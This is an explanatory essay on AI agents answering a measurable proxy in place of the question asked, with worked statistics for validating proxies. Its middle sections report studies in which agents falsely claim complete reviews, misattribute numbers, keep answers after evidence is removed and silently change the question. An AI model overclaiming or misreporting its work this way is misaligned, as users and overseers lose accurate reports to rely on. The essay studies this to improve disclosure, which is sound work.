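Turning a loose request into something measurable is a necessary and ordinary part of research. If the agent had the subscription records and defined "keep" as "still paying twelve months after the switch", it would make the manager's question more exact without changing the outcome she cares about. Closing times would be a good measure if she had asked whether support was getting faster.

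A stand-in can also be a sensible choice when the target is hard to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice. The programme aims partly to save money, insurers record costs well, and sicker patients do cost more on average. A Society of Actuaries review of ten leading algorithms had also used cost to judge accuracy. The failure was discovered only when someone checked whether the same cost reflected the same level of health in Black and White patients. That check required health data on patients who already had scores, which the hospital already held.

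An agent that has only a proxy can still help the manager. It could tell her that it can't measure retention yet, report the closing rate without calling it retention, and explain what would have to be true for that rate to predict retention. She may know things that the log doesn't record, such as why customers left last year, and could judge whether those conditions are plausible.

Competent analysts can choose different definitions for the same loosely worded question. Zhang, Parra and colleagues don't claim that their reference estimates come from the only defensible analysis. A definition that differs from an expert's is a fault only if it contradicts something the user specified, or if the user would reject it on seeing it. The user can reject it only if the agent states it in the answer.

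## Whether the answer reveals that the question was changed

When an agent bases its forecast on ticket closing times, it matters whether it tells the manager so, even if the forecast turns out to be right. If she knows that tickets now close faster, she can judge for herself what that implies about subscriptions, but if the agent tells her only that customers will stay, she has no reason to suspect that it measured something other than what she asked about.

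### Three answers from the same log

Suppose the chatbot closed 80% of tickets within a day in its trial month, compared with 60% for the staff. The agent could write any of these answers:

| Answer | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed | "Yes. Moving support to the chatbot will keep more customers for a year." |
| Disclosed | "The chatbot closed 80% of tickets within a day, compared with 60% for the staff. I have no data on subscriptions. I expect more customers to stay, but only if quick closing means as much to them with a chatbot as it did with the staff." |
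| Abstaining | "I can't tell from the ticket log whether the chatbot will keep more customers, because the log doesn't show who stays. To find out, assign customers to the chatbot or the staff at random and compare their subscriptions after a year." |

If the agent doesn't disclose that it changed the question, the manager will probably assume that it looked at subscriptions, and she can only decide whether to trust it. When the agent discloses the change, she can discount the 80% at once if she knows that the desk started closing tickets automatically that month. An abstention protects her from a false conclusion and lets her know what data to collect, but it leaves out the closing rate, which is weak but useful evidence.

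Checking the answers against what happened a year later would not reveal this difference. If retention rises, the answer that doesn't disclose the changed question is correct, and most scoring rules give no credit for abstaining (CausalDS is an exception).

Disclosure can also be partial. An agent that writes "retention indicators improved by 20 points" uses the target's name for the proxy. Another agent might mention the missing subscription data only in a note at the end of a long report, where the manager may never see it.

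### Claiming a complete review

The best measurements of disclosure concern how much of the work an agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files in five tasks, which included vetting mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. The files fit within every model's context window, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of touched files.

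In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. The researchers had planted defects in the files so they could see what each kind of report concealed.

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Complete reviews, for comparison | | 32.4% |

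The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because agents admitted gaps more often on the proofs, where defects were harder to find. But someone who reads an honest report knows that part of the work remains. The false claims of completeness didn't cause the missed defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it and 1.8% of the time otherwise. But a user who is falsely told that the work is complete doesn't know that lines went unread, and so has no reason to look further.

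The share of incomplete reviews that either claimed to be complete or didn't mention the gap ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 would have looked like the most honest model in a test that counted only false statements, because it claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model. But in another 65.9% of those runs, it didn't mention the gap.

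In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required or prohibited delegating parts of the review to subagents. Requiring delegation produced more complete reviews, but each model still failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

A possible cause is training in which the grader sees a convincing final report but can't tell whether the agent did the work. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to such graders, and reduced the false claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The study did not test this explanation directly.

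These rates come from five tasks that the researchers made demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore probably overstate how often agents overclaim on easier work.

A review falsely presented as complete changes one component of the estimand, the population. The user asked about defects in all the files, but the answer covered only the files the agent opened.

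### Real numbers with the wrong label

An agent can show the user every number and still mislead them if some of the numbers measure something other than what the text says. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions proposed by scientists. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

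Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that most of the agents' unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than made up. They tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files by hand, and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. The remaining 53 were unsupported. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

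One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files that figure was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching entry was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. That match could be a coincidence, so a few of the 47 may be numbers without a source. The equivalent at the support desk would be a report that the chatbot "kept 92% of customers", where 92% was the share of customers who received a reply.

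Searching the files for a reported number rarely catches this error, because the number is usually there. Such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better but still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers when shown the same extracts as the human labellers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the agent's files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct, but most of the numbers it couldn't certify were correct too. A reader can therefore rely on its approvals, but can't assume the remaining numbers are false.

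The count of 114 failures depends on the language model that graded the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and setup, twice as many passed.

### Answers that survive the loss of their evidence

An agent can also analyse the right dataset and then answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026) looked for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data that lacked the evidence for the expected answer and another that favoured a different option. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

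Three Claude models gave the expected answer 95% of the time with the original data and still gave it 83% of the time with no data. Zhang and Li therefore defined evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or warns the user when the evidence is missing, and switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed. The Claude models scored 41% on this measure.

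In one run, the agent was asked which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a dataset from which the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, and the benchmark marked this as correct. PECAM1 is a good answer if the question is which gene usually marks these cells, but the user had asked about this dataset. The manager would face the same problem if the agent cited her ticket log while relying on what it had read about chatbots at other companies.

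When the evidence was missing, the agents reported in 35% of runs that the data couldn't be used to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%, mostly without mentioning a conflict. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because on ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%.

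A biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts established knowledge, but would be expected to say so. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often (67%).

Agents failed to report missing evidence partly because the original questions had no option for insufficient data. Adding that option cut the credit that Claude agents got for the old answer after the evidence was gone by more than half, without lowering their accuracy on intact data. The agents also filled in a separate field on whether the data supported their answer. Those that kept the old answer after a reversal claimed full support only 13% of the time, compared with 84% for those that switched. Someone who read only the answers would have missed this difference, so asking an agent explicitly whether the data support its answer is useful.

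Empty search results create a similar problem. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined agents that query online data services, some of which return an empty result instead of an error when a search term is slightly wrong. An empty result shows only that the search matched nothing, but in 94 runs that ended with one, agents wrongly told the user that nothing existed in 41% of cases, and in 28% they did so without hedging.

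### How models read other people's substitutions

Agents also pick up substitutions from the documents they read. Medical researchers use "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for instance by drawing attention away from a primary outcome that showed no significant benefit. The primary outcome is the one a trial was set up to measure, so drawing attention away from it substitutes a different question.

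*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 30 cancer-trial abstracts that contained spin and a neutral rewrite of each. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a 2014 study, human experts answering the same question rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average after reading the version with spin. The models' average gap was 3.38 points, and every model had a larger gap than the experts.

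Disclosure alone did not prevent this. In one abstract, time until breast cancer progressed did not differ significantly between two treatments (p = 0.43). The version with spin gives that result but calls the new treatment "at least as effective" and highlights how long responses lasted among patients who responded. The neutral version concludes that the new treatment was not more effective.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin with 97% accuracy, but even the models that were good at detecting it had larger gaps than the experts. Telling the models which abstracts contained spin reduced the average gap to 1.94 points, and asking them to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced it to 1.14.

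Some of the gap may be reasonable, because the two versions sometimes emphasise different results. For a cervical screening trial, the passage with spin reports a favourable comparison among women with mild abnormalities, while the neutral passage reports the overall comparison, which was not significant. A reader who sees only the favourable comparison has some reason to give a higher rating. But the experts read the same pairs, so this doesn't explain why the models' gap was so much larger.

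Yun and colleagues also tested the models on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, but there were no human ratings to compare it with. Giving the models their own guesses about which abstracts contained spin didn't help this time.

The models in the study, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on 2026 models. The 3.38-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for current systems. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the narrower task of judging whether the outcome a trial reported matches its planned primary outcome.

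### How often agents silently change the question

The studies of agents' reports show that agents often claim more than their work supports, but not how often they answer a different question without saying so. Measuring that requires knowing what the user wanted, what the agent estimated and what the agent told the user. Smyth and colleagues checked how many files the agents read, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked numbers against files. CAUSALVERIFY compared analysis plans with stated questions, and the Station researchers inferred from their agents' records that the agents had drifted towards measurable scores, but neither tested what a user would have learned from the answer.

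Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They collected 203 cases in which a researcher had rephrased a question after seeing an AI research agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. For example, they might remove the mention of the pandemic from a question about home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three agents answered both versions, and a language model scored how well every answer met the needs expressed in the full question.

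Removing the scope or the precise technical terms usually lowered the scores, but the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. The agents had written well-sourced answers that didn't meet the user's need. Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The last was the most common for all three agents. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and rarely asked.

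Runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs without one in three of four comparisons, possibly because agents noticed only the more ambiguous requests. A stated assumption still helps the user by showing her that the agent has answered a different question. The score didn't capture this benefit because it measured how well the answer covered the original question.

We can't infer from these results how often the manager's agent would mislead her. A shortened question can be a valid broader question, and an agent that answers it as written has made no mistake. The tested agents were also missing a detail of the request, whereas the manager's agent lacks data on the outcome. Two of the three tested agents were small models, and the third used GPT-5.4.

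*AM-Bench* (2026) shows why a user may not notice the problem. When a task's constraints were missing or vague, the share of runs in which agents completed the task fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that met the constraints fell by 73 points. Unclear goals were easier to spot because many agents failed to finish or stopped to ask.

A more direct test would be to show people only the agent's final answer and ask which outcome the agent measured. If most readers of the support-desk report said "subscriptions", the substitution would be effectively undisclosed, even if a footnote mentioned closing times.

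### Asking before answering

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask, but the evidence suggests that agents ask less often than their stated judgments imply. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. The models had to choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. For 48 of the scenarios, they also had to carry out the task with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

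The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unclear. When a written rule determined the right decision, the three models tested were right 97–100% of the time. The manager might therefore benefit from including a rule in her request, such as "check with me before using anything except subscription data to measure retention". However, most of the scenarios concern permission. The human annotators agreed that a missing fact was the reason to stop in only 8 scenarios, so the benchmark provides little evidence on clarifying questions.

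In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions help. They removed information from task instructions and let agents question a simulated user who knew the original request. On one set of 100 tasks, all of which Claude Opus 4.5 had completed with the full instructions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without asking and on 78% when it could ask. Vague wording could be harder to handle than missing wording, because a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption. The manager's phrase "keep more customers" could lead to the same mistake.

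More questions don't always produce better results. On those tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet both improved by 32 points. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was too busy to disturb, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs and made 16.7 points more progress than without asking. When they told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, so the 142 additional questions added only 8.9 points.

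Many of the questions agents ask are unhelpful. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% asked about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. All three studies used simulated users, who don't lose patience, so unnecessary questions probably do more harm with real users.

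The manager's agent needs to ask very little, such as whether she can get the subscription records and, if she can't, whether she wants a report on closing times instead. It should ask these separately. In Pochampally's tests, agents acted after a plain "yes" 97.5% of the time when they had asked only for permission, but 75% of the time when they had asked for permission and information together, because a "yes" didn't supply the information.

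## How to test a proxy before relying on it

If the manager can supply subscription records or the results of earlier experiments at the support desk, the agent can test whether closing times are a good enough guide to retention. Most methods for this come from drug trials, and researchers have recently adapted some of them to the automated scores that developers use to judge AI systems.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates |
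|---|---|---|
| Trial-level validation | Many past experiments that measured both the proxy and the target | How well a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the target |
| Surrogate index | A new experiment on the proxies, and older records of proxies and target together | The effect on the target that the proxies imply |
| Audited sample | The proxy for every case and the target for a random few | The target's average, corrected for the proxy's average error |
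| Sensitivity analysis | An estimate and a suspected flaw in it | How large the flaw must be to reverse the conclusion |

### Comparing effects across past experiments

A proxy that predicts which patients will do well may still be a poor guide to which treatments work. After drug treatment for breast cancer, pathologists sometimes find no tumour left at surgery, which doctors call a complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had later relapses and other serious events at 0.44 times the rate of the rest. But the treatments' effects on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those later events (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%). *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy* describes the same problem in lung cancer.

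Direct effects and common causes can both produce such a gap, as they do in the surrogate paradox. Buyse and colleagues argue that the most important reason may be that doctors react to the proxy. Doctors often give more aggressive treatment to patients whose tumours did not respond. If that treatment works, patients given a drug with a low response rate can survive as long as those given a drug with a high one. Similarly, a support desk that phones every customer with an open ticket could weaken the link between ticket-closing rates and customer retention.

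The remedy is to compare effects across experiments instead of outcomes across people. Suppose the company has run three experiments, each lasting a year, on a new ticket form, extra staff and weekend cover. These changes raised the closing rate by 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, and retention by 1, 2 and 3 points. A line through these results predicts that the chatbot, which raises the closing rate by 20 points, will raise retention by 4.

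If a fourth experiment found that scripted replies raised the closing rate by 20 points and lowered retention by 1, the best-fitting line would slope slightly downwards and predict a retention gain of only 0.5 points for the chatbot. Even that may be too optimistic, because scripted replies resemble a chatbot more than the other past changes do.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed measuring the strength of this relationship with the trial-level R². In its simpler form, with α for a treatment's effect on the proxy and β for its effect on the target, it is

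R² = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) × Var(β)).

An R² of 1 means the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the target exactly. The first three experiments at the desk have an R² of 1, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.14 (ignoring sampling error).

A single experiment gives only one data point, which isn't enough to estimate the relationship. Buyse and colleagues partly got around this by treating each hospital in a large trial as a small trial of its own. A company could do the same with its branches, but if they all tried the same change, it would learn little about how a different change would behave. In one of their examples, a trial of a drug for an eye disease, the proxy was the change in patients' vision after six months and the target was the change after a year. The R² was 0.69, which Buyse and colleagues considered too low even though the proxy and the target both measured vision.

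*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* recounts two objections to judging a proxy by R². It isn't obvious how high R² has to be, and unless it is exactly 1, some error in predicting the target remains however large the new trial is. Measuring the target itself in a large enough trial can make the error as small as one likes.

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a non-zero effect on the target. On a plot of past trials, it is the proxy effect at which the edge of the 95% prediction band around the fitted line crosses zero effect on the target.

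In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) used 20 trials to calculate how much a new treatment must improve a proxy before one can predict that it affects survival. In early disease, the treatment must reduce the rate of relapse or death by at least 7%. In advanced disease, it must reduce the rate of progression or death by at least 14%, or 23% if one leaves out a single trial of 150 patients with unusually large benefits. These thresholds assume that the new trial measures the effect on the proxy perfectly. In practice, the whole confidence interval for that effect should lie beyond the threshold.

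The method also assumes that the next treatment will follow the pattern of past ones. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² was 0.98 across ten trials run when patients had few options after their disease progressed. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of effective later treatments can weaken the link between proxy and outcome, which would make this another case of regime change.

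Researchers don't always apply the standard they cite. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed studies of one common cancer proxy and found 47 that declared it valid. Only 24 of these reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

An agent that searches a log for the best proxy also needs to test its choice on data it didn't use in the search, because some candidates will look good by chance. Hughes and colleagues used about two thirds of their data to screen 258 groups of genes for early signs of how well a flu vaccine works. They then tested a score built from the seven best groups on the rest.

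### Releasing AI systems on test scores alone

Developers of AI products have a similar problem when they change a prompt or swap one model for another. They can score the new version on a fixed set of test tasks, but they want to know how it will affect real users, and measuring that takes an A/B test. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) treats each past change as a trial and derives a rule for whether to release a new change, drop it or A/B test it.

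In Schultzberg's running example, the product is a customer-support agent. The average past change raised its test score by 0.5 points and the share of problems it truly resolved by 0.05 points, and the trial-level R² is 0.6. If a new change raises the test score by x points, the predicted effect on users is

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093 (x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.216. The probability that the change doesn't help users is Φ(−m(x)/0.216), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 10% at x = 2.94, so a team willing to accept that risk can release any change that gains at least 2.94 points. It can drop any change that loses at least 3.02 points. These two groups make up 14% and 6% of changes, which means that even with a fairly good proxy, four changes in five still need an A/B test.

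*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a similar threshold for medical trials, which can differ between groups of patients.

Noise in past experiments hides part of the relationship between the proxy and the outcome. In the example, a team that correlated its past results without correcting for noise would get an R² of 0.24 instead of 0.6. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error from the observed variances. The correction works well on average, but a team with 100 past changes can still get a wrong estimate by chance. In simulations with a 5% limit on the share of releases that don't help users, the true share exceeded the limit for one in five such teams.

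The tests often rely on another language model to judge the answers, and a judge's mistakes are harder to correct than noise. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate for the old and new versions, the measured improvement is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 times the true one. An improvement of 2 percentage points then looks like 1.7. This does no harm as long as the factor is the same for every change.

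Now suppose the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's good answers instead of 90%, perhaps because of their style. If 65% of the new version's answers are good, the extra rejections lower its measured score by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The 2-point improvement then looks like a 0.25-point loss, and running more test tasks only makes that wrong figure more precise. To detect the problem, the team needs people to check a sample of answers from both versions.

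Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the target was how many people clicked. The R² was 0.023. The threshold for release was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so the rule required an A/B test for every headline. That is correct for a weak proxy, but clarity was an unlikely proxy for clicks, so the result is little evidence of how the method works with proxies that better match their targets.

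The rule works only when the changes being compared are of the same kind. Schultzberg constructed an example in which two kinds of change each have an R² of zero but have an R² of 0.81 when pooled. A team therefore has to decide which changes to group together before it looks at the results. Using the rule also reduces the evidence for checking it, because the team doesn't measure the effect of changes it releases without an A/B test. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random fraction of those changes anyway.

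### Combining several proxies into an index

The support desk may have no archive of past experiments, but it probably has old tickets that somebody could match to subscription records. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, use such records to combine several early measurements into a forecast of the long-term outcome. With S for the proxies and X for what the company knew about the customer beforehand, the index is

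f(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst estimates f from the old records, applies it to everyone in the new experiment, and compares the groups:

Effect on Y = E[f(S, X) | T = 1] − E[f(S, X) | T = 0].

This calculation earlier gave 86% retention for the chatbot and 82% for the staff, with ticket closure within a day as the only proxy. It used the staff's retention rates of 90% for customers whose tickets closed within a day and 70% for the others.

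Adding a second proxy, such as whether customers contact the company again about the same problem, can change the estimate. Suppose the old records show that among customers whose tickets closed within a day, 95% of those who didn't contact the company again stayed, compared with 75% of those who did. A quarter of the staff's quickly closed tickets led to another contact, which gives the same 90% retention as before. If half of the chatbot's quickly closed tickets lead to another contact, the index predicts only 85% retention for its quickly closed tickets. Predicted retention across all the chatbot's tickets is then 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 70 = 82%, which eliminates its advantage over the staff.

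The calculation is valid under three assumptions:

- The company assigned customers to the chatbot or the staff at random, or at least on the basis of X alone.
- The proxies screen off the treatment. Among customers with the same S and X, those who had the chatbot are as likely to stay as those who had the staff. This is Prentice's criterion, applied to the whole set of proxies instead of just one.
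- The old records are comparable to the new experiment, so that the same S and X predict the same retention in both.

The company controls only the random assignment. Adding proxies makes screening off more plausible. Repeat contacts, for example, captured a harm that closing times had missed. But even many proxies will miss a harm that leaves no early trace, such as customers quietly deciding not to renew.

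Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over the full nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from measuring the effect directly. The proxies were early values of the outcome itself, which makes success more likely but, as the eye-disease trial shows, doesn't guarantee it. A company could likewise include cancellations from the first three months in its index.

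### Correcting a proxy with a small audited sample

Sometimes the target is measurable but too expensive to measure for everyone. Suppose the manager wants to know how many of the chatbot's 10,000 tickets ended with the problem solved. An automated judge reads the transcripts and marks 80% as solved. The company then phones 200 randomly chosen customers. In 26 cases, the judge marked the problem as solved but the customer says it wasn't. In 2 cases, the judge marked it as unsolved but the customer says it was solved. The judge's average is too high by (26 − 2)/200 = 0.12, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

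In general, with f for the proxy's value, N for all cases and n for the audited ones,

estimate = (average of f over all N) + (average of Y − f over the n audited cases).

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Predictions, which are easy to collect, supply most of the data, and the audited cases remove the bias. The uncertainty comes from both averages. The 10,000 judgments contribute a standard error of 0.004 and the 200 phone calls contribute 0.025, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.73. An interval based on the judge alone would run from 0.79 to 0.81, which is much narrower but excludes the true value. An estimate from the 200 phone calls alone would also be unbiased, but its margin of error would be about 6.5 points instead of 5. The gain is modest because the judge makes many errors, and a proxy that was wrong more often could make the estimate less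 precise than the phone calls alone.

The audited cases have to be a random sample of the cases the company wants to know about. If satisfied customers are more likely to answer the phone, the correction will be too small. A correction learned from the staff's tickets may also be wrong for the chatbot's tickets.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) addresses that last problem for AI systems. Five systems each answered 4,961 prompts that people had sent to chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. The systems were a Llama model, an identical copy, a larger Llama model, the first model with different instructions, and a version that was deliberately unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, scored every answer. The scores treated as the truth came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

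Their method uses a small set of GPT-5 scores to learn how the cheap judge's scores translate into GPT-5's. It then adds a correction like the one above and widens the intervals to allow for uncertainty in the translation. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time, whereas intervals computed without any of these steps never contained it in 50 repetitions. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy, which the researchers designed to break the method.

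Ranking was much easier than estimating levels. The raw scores ordered pairs of policies correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the version of the method that also accounted for answer length. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better may therefore gain little from the correction, unless the judge favours one system's style.

Landesberg and Narayan test whether a translation learned on the first model also works for another policy by checking whether its average error there is zero. The copy, the larger model and the model with different instructions all passed. The unhelpful policy failed because its translated scores were too high by 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked last, but an estimate of its quality would have been badly wrong, so the method does not report one.

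They recommend 50 to 200 expensive labels per policy for this check. That is enough to find an error of 0.31 but may be too few for smaller ones. In the phone survey, 200 calls gave a margin of error of 5 points, so the company could easily miss a bias as large as the chatbot's predicted 4-point advantage. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,800 calls. The check can also miss errors that average to zero, for instance if the judge scores long answers too high and short ones too low.

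The experiment also has no human ratings, so it tests only how well the method predicts GPT-5's ratings. If GPT-5 shares a bias with the cheap judge, the check can't detect it. The method is sensitive to how the audited sample is chosen. In a separate test on pairs of answers, the first answer won in 51% of pairs. When the researchers calibrated on a sample where it won in only 30%, the estimate was off by 0.14. An older correction, based on the judge's error rates, stayed nearly unbiased in that test, but it was less precise when the calibration sample matched the test set.

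The company cannot yet audit its forecast of retention itself. No customer has used the chatbot for a year, so there is no result to compare with the forecast.

### Asking how wrong the assumption would have to be

When the target can't be checked, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

The manager can first consider direct harm, which is anything about the chatbot that makes customers leave but isn't reflected in closing times. With closing within a day as its only proxy, the index puts the chatbot 4 points ahead. That lead disappears if direct harm makes the chatbot's customers, on average, 4 points less likely to stay than the staff's customers whose tickets closed equally fast. Losing more than one customer in 25 this way is easy to imagine and would reverse the conclusion, so the forecast is fragile. If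 the lead were 15 points, the manager could reasonably believe in it despite some direct harm.

A hidden common cause needs a different calculation. If a problem lowers retention by g, and its share of open tickets is higher by d than its share of closed ones, it creates a false retention gap of g × d. In the ticket log from earlier, customers whose tickets closed within a day were 18.75 points more likely to stay. Hard problems lowered retention by 30 points and made up 87.5% of the open tickets but only 25% of the closed ones. The false gap is therefore 0.30 × 0.625 = 0.1875, the whole difference. A cause that lowered retention by 20 points would have to be about 94 points more common among open tickets to explain the whole gap, and one that lowered it by less than 18.75 points could not explain it alone.

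The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017, condenses this into one number. If RR is the observed ratio of risks, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the log, 36.25% of customers with open tickets leave, compared with 17.5% of those with closed tickets, so the risk ratio (RR) is 2.07 and the E-value (E) is about 3.6. A hidden cause could explain the whole association between open tickets and leaving if it were 3.6 times as common among open tickets as among closed ones and made customers 3.6 times as likely to leave, but a cause weaker in both respects could not. Hard problems are 3.5 times as common among open tickets and make customers four times as likely to leave, which is just enough to explain the association.

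These numbers are only useful alongside a judgment about which causes are plausible. The causes the company records can inform that judgment. If the strongest of them only doubles the risk of leaving, an unrecorded cause that quadruples it might seem far-fetched, although anyone who has worked on a support desk would quickly think of difficult problems. A sensitivity analysis that considers one flaw at a time can also make a conclusion look safer than it is. A direct harm of 2 points wouldn't by itself erase the chatbot's 4-point lead. But the lead is a fifth of the 20-point gap in retention between quickly closed tickets and the rest, so if a hidden cause produced half of that gap, the lead would be only 2 points and the same harm would cancel it.

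### A procedure for an agent

An agent that can measure only a proxy could work through these steps:

1. Write down the estimand and show it to the user.
2. Name the proxy, and keep calling it by that name in the answer.
3. State the link between the proxy and the target that the answer assumes.
4. Check the link against data on the target. If there are none, calculate how badly the link would have to fail to reverse the conclusion.
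5. Answer if the link has passed a check precise enough for the decision. Qualify the answer if it depends on a link that is plausible but unchecked. Abstain if a plausible failure of the link would reverse it.

Researchers have tested some of these steps in agents, mostly one at a time. In CAUSALVERIFY, models did much better when given a precise design and fixed conventions. Some of the designs they wrote themselves didn't match the question, so the user should see the estimand before the agent starts.

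*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026), from Netflix, describes an agent that estimates the effect of a treatment from non-experimental data. A person writes the plan, including the treatment, the outcome and their possible common causes. The agent runs a standard analysis with built-in checks, such as whether the people who received the treatment are comparable to people who didn't. It then critiques the results and can refuse to certify them.

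Chou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 different amounts of help on ten simulated datasets with known answers. When the model had only the plan, a sample of the data and the location of the full file, its estimates were unrelated to the known answers. With the full procedure, it recovered the answer in nine of the ten datasets. The first condition is a weak comparison because the model couldn't run any code. But the full procedure was also more accurate than letting the model write its own code, even when it had instructions to use a suitable statistical method.

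The critic's refusals were also informative. Across 231 simulated datasets, the 39 estimates it rejected had larger errors and less reliable intervals than the ones it accepted. In another test, the agent had to recover the result of a real job-training experiment after the researchers replaced its control group with people from a general survey. With one survey, the typical error was 52% of the true effect, and the critic refused to certify the result in 19 of 20 attempts.

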